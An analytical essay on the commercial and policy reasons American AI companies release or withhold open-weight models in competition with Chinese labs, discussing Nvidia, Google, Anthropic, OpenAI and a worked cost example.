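In March 2026, Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to gentic.news' *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion to Open-Source AI, Aiming to Reshape the Ecosystem* (2026). That is more than $5 billion a year, over 170 times the yearly funding for Ai2's open models. Nvidia gains whenever more people run AI on its hardware. It also has a defensive reason, according to Fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its biggest customers, want to rely less on its chips, and companies running open models could replace some of that business.

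Huang talks about American leadership, but he also defended Chinese open models and rejected the fear that they would drive American companies out of business. An executive who mainly wanted American models to beat Chinese ones would have had mixed feelings about a ban. An American developer who runs Kimi on Nvidia hardware is as good a customer for Nvidia as one who runs Nemotron. Huang also argued that free models introduce people to AI and that many of them later pay for closed services. When he called for wider access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, he wanted it offered as a service and did not ask for its weights.

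Nvidia is also one of the few American companies that could plausibly publish a model better than any Chinese open one. OpenAI and Anthropic hold back because such a release would hurt their large hosted businesses, and Nvidia has no such business. The Action Plan's goal of "leading" open models therefore depends on companies like Nvidia, or on public money, because companies that sell access have good reason not to release open models better than China's. Nvidia has a motive to release one, but so far its Nemotron 3 Ultra trails even Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6.

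Google began publishing its Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before DeepSeek released R1, and kept its Gemini models closed throughout. The largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, had 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single powerful chip. A small free model brings developers to Google's tools and cloud without replacing Gemini. Google was already releasing small models and keeping larger ones closed before Washington took much interest in Chinese models, so Gemma is evidence that commercial motives alone can produce this pattern.

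New companies respond to the contest differently because they have no hosted revenue and need investors. Reflection AI, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from backers including Nvidia, and presented itself as an American, open answer to labs like DeepSeek. Competition with Chinese labs is part of such a company's pitch to investors. Government statements could matter more to these companies than to OpenAI, because an investor who believes that Washington wants an American champion may expect contracts or protection to follow. But the funding round shows only what investors found persuasive, and Reflection still has to build a model that developers prefer to Qwen.

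### Anthropic

Anthropic was the most prominent company missing from the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his post of 27 July, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI and use it for military or police power. This could happen whether or not anyone publishes weights, and the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. He also had a separate, smaller worry about misuse and badly aligned models, where he thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones.

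Anthropic sees little value in officials' enthusiasm for American open models. If the danger is the Chinese government's strongest model, more downloads of an American one do not reduce it. Amodei repeated Anthropic's requests for chip controls, limits on distillation and mandatory testing. He also disputed the letter's suggestion that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute even in a good case.

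Amodei's argument about dangerous models explains why Anthropic would not publish Mythos, but not why it has published none of its older models. Chinese open models have overtaken many of those, so by his description an old, harmless Claude would be a public good. The worked example doesn't explain the decision either, since customers who want a model that good and cheap can already get one.

Fear of copying may be one reason Anthropic does not publish its old models. According to the Manhattan Institute, leading labs hold back even older models partly because they fear distillation. A published old model might also take customers from Anthropic's cheaper current ones, and outsiders could study its weights to learn about training methods the company still uses. Anthropic may also think that publishing is not worth the attention it would take. These are all ordinary commercial reasons, and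 Amodei mentions none of them in the post.

Amodei's policy requests also suit Anthropic's business. Limits on distillation protect its main product, and a mandatory pre-release test burdens open-weight developers more, because they cannot fix a failure after release. A ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic even more, but he publicly called such bans protectionist and of little use against bad actors. The private lobbying reported by the *New York Times* is hard to reconcile with the tone of his post, though a company can oppose a blanket ban and still want narrower limits.

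### How the contest encourages secrecy

The contest with China also gives companies reasons to publish less, and these grow stronger as a model improves. Models with published weights are the easiest to distil. A Chinese lab needs hidden accounts and resellers to get answers from Claude, and Anthropic can try to cut it off, but the same lab can run OpenAI's gpt-oss on its own machines for as long as it likes and see the model's full reasoning.

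Suppose, in the same invented example, that a rival learns enough from a published model that is ahead of Chinese ones to cost the company $25 million in later sales, but only $3 million from a model at the Chinese level. The company would now lose $65 million by publishing the better model, instead of $40 million. It would still gain $2 million by publishing the ordinary one, but it would lose money if copying cost it $6 million rather than $3 million. Even a modest expected loss from copying can therefore make it unprofitable to publish models that Chinese labs have already matched. That could explain why American companies open so few of them, and why the Manhattan Institute describes their releases as one-offs that developers cannot plan around.

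Official language probably makes this worse. Since July 2026, officials have described copying from American models as theft and a national-security threat. A company that has spent a year telling Washington its model's outputs need protection would look odd publishing the weights, which reveal far more. Kitson reports that Wang, by contrast, expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes it. His position fits the Action Plan's goal of having foreigners build on American models, but conflicts with the security agencies' view of what Chinese labs do with them. Officials have never said which of these views should take priority when a company decides whether to publish a strong model.

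Governments now also treat the best models as strategic assets, as Washington did in June with Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6. Beijing's talks about limiting foreign access covered even unreleased models, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). American export rules generally don't restrict published weights, but a company whose hosted model had just worried the NSA would be taking a risk if it relied on that to publish the model's weights.

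OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that its new model was the first to reach its critical level for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI could not plausibly release Astra's weights on the basis it gave for gpt-oss, which was that the model stayed below a lower threshold. At Astra's level of capability, safety, commercial interest and the government's wishes all favour closed weights, so an outside observer can't tell which of them decided the matter.

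The June suspension also unintentionally increased businesses' interest in open models, including Chinese ones, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026). Some customers had built products on closed models and learned that the government could cut off their access. A model that nobody can switch off is now worth more to them, so an American company would gain more than before by publishing one.

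Competition with China gives companies less to lose by publishing ordinary models and more to lose by publishing their best ones. This leaves American open models behind Chinese ones, some way short of the Action Plan's goal.

### How to tell official framing from ordinary commerce

Public statements won't show how much the official framing affects release decisions, because every American company that mentions China also has a commercial reason to publish or withhold its models. Internal documents would be better evidence. The House committees, which obtained such documents from companies that use Chinese models, could also ask OpenAI and Meta for documents on why they opened some models and kept others closed. Memos from early 2025 about customers leaving for DeepSeek would suggest commercial motives, while memos about what the White House was likely to reward would suggest that the official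 framing mattered.

Retired models are a cleaner test than most of whether labs release models to win official favour. Once a lab stops selling a model, it no longer earns hosting revenue from it, and publishing it costs only the business it takes from newer models. If closed labs still keep such models private, the reason must be that lost business, concerns about copying, safety or liability, or a lack of interest. Publishing retired models that Chinese labs had long since passed would be an easy way to earn official favour, and labs would do it regularly if that were a strong motive, but they do not.

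No American company with a large hosted business has released an open-weight model clearly better than any Chinese one. In the worked example, such a release leaves the company worse off unless it gets some outside reward. If one soon followed a federal contract or legal protection, that favour would be a good explanation.

The French company Mistral gets nothing from American officials for publishing weights, yet Kitson reports that it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, to challenge Chinese dominance in open weights. Ordinary competition with Chinese labs therefore seems to be enough to prompt a release. But European governments want AI that neither Washington nor Beijing controls, so Mistral may be seeking their favour.

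The Commerce Department's November chip rule may unintentionally provide the best test of whether Chinese competition or official encouragement leads American companies to release open models. The rule could slow the Chinese labs while officials presumably continue to praise American open models. If companies such as OpenAI and Meta publish less once Chinese releases decline, Chinese competition was driving their releases. If they keep publishing at the same rate, official encouragement becomes a more plausible cause, though so do Meta's advertising business and habit. Nvidia will probably keep publishing in either case.
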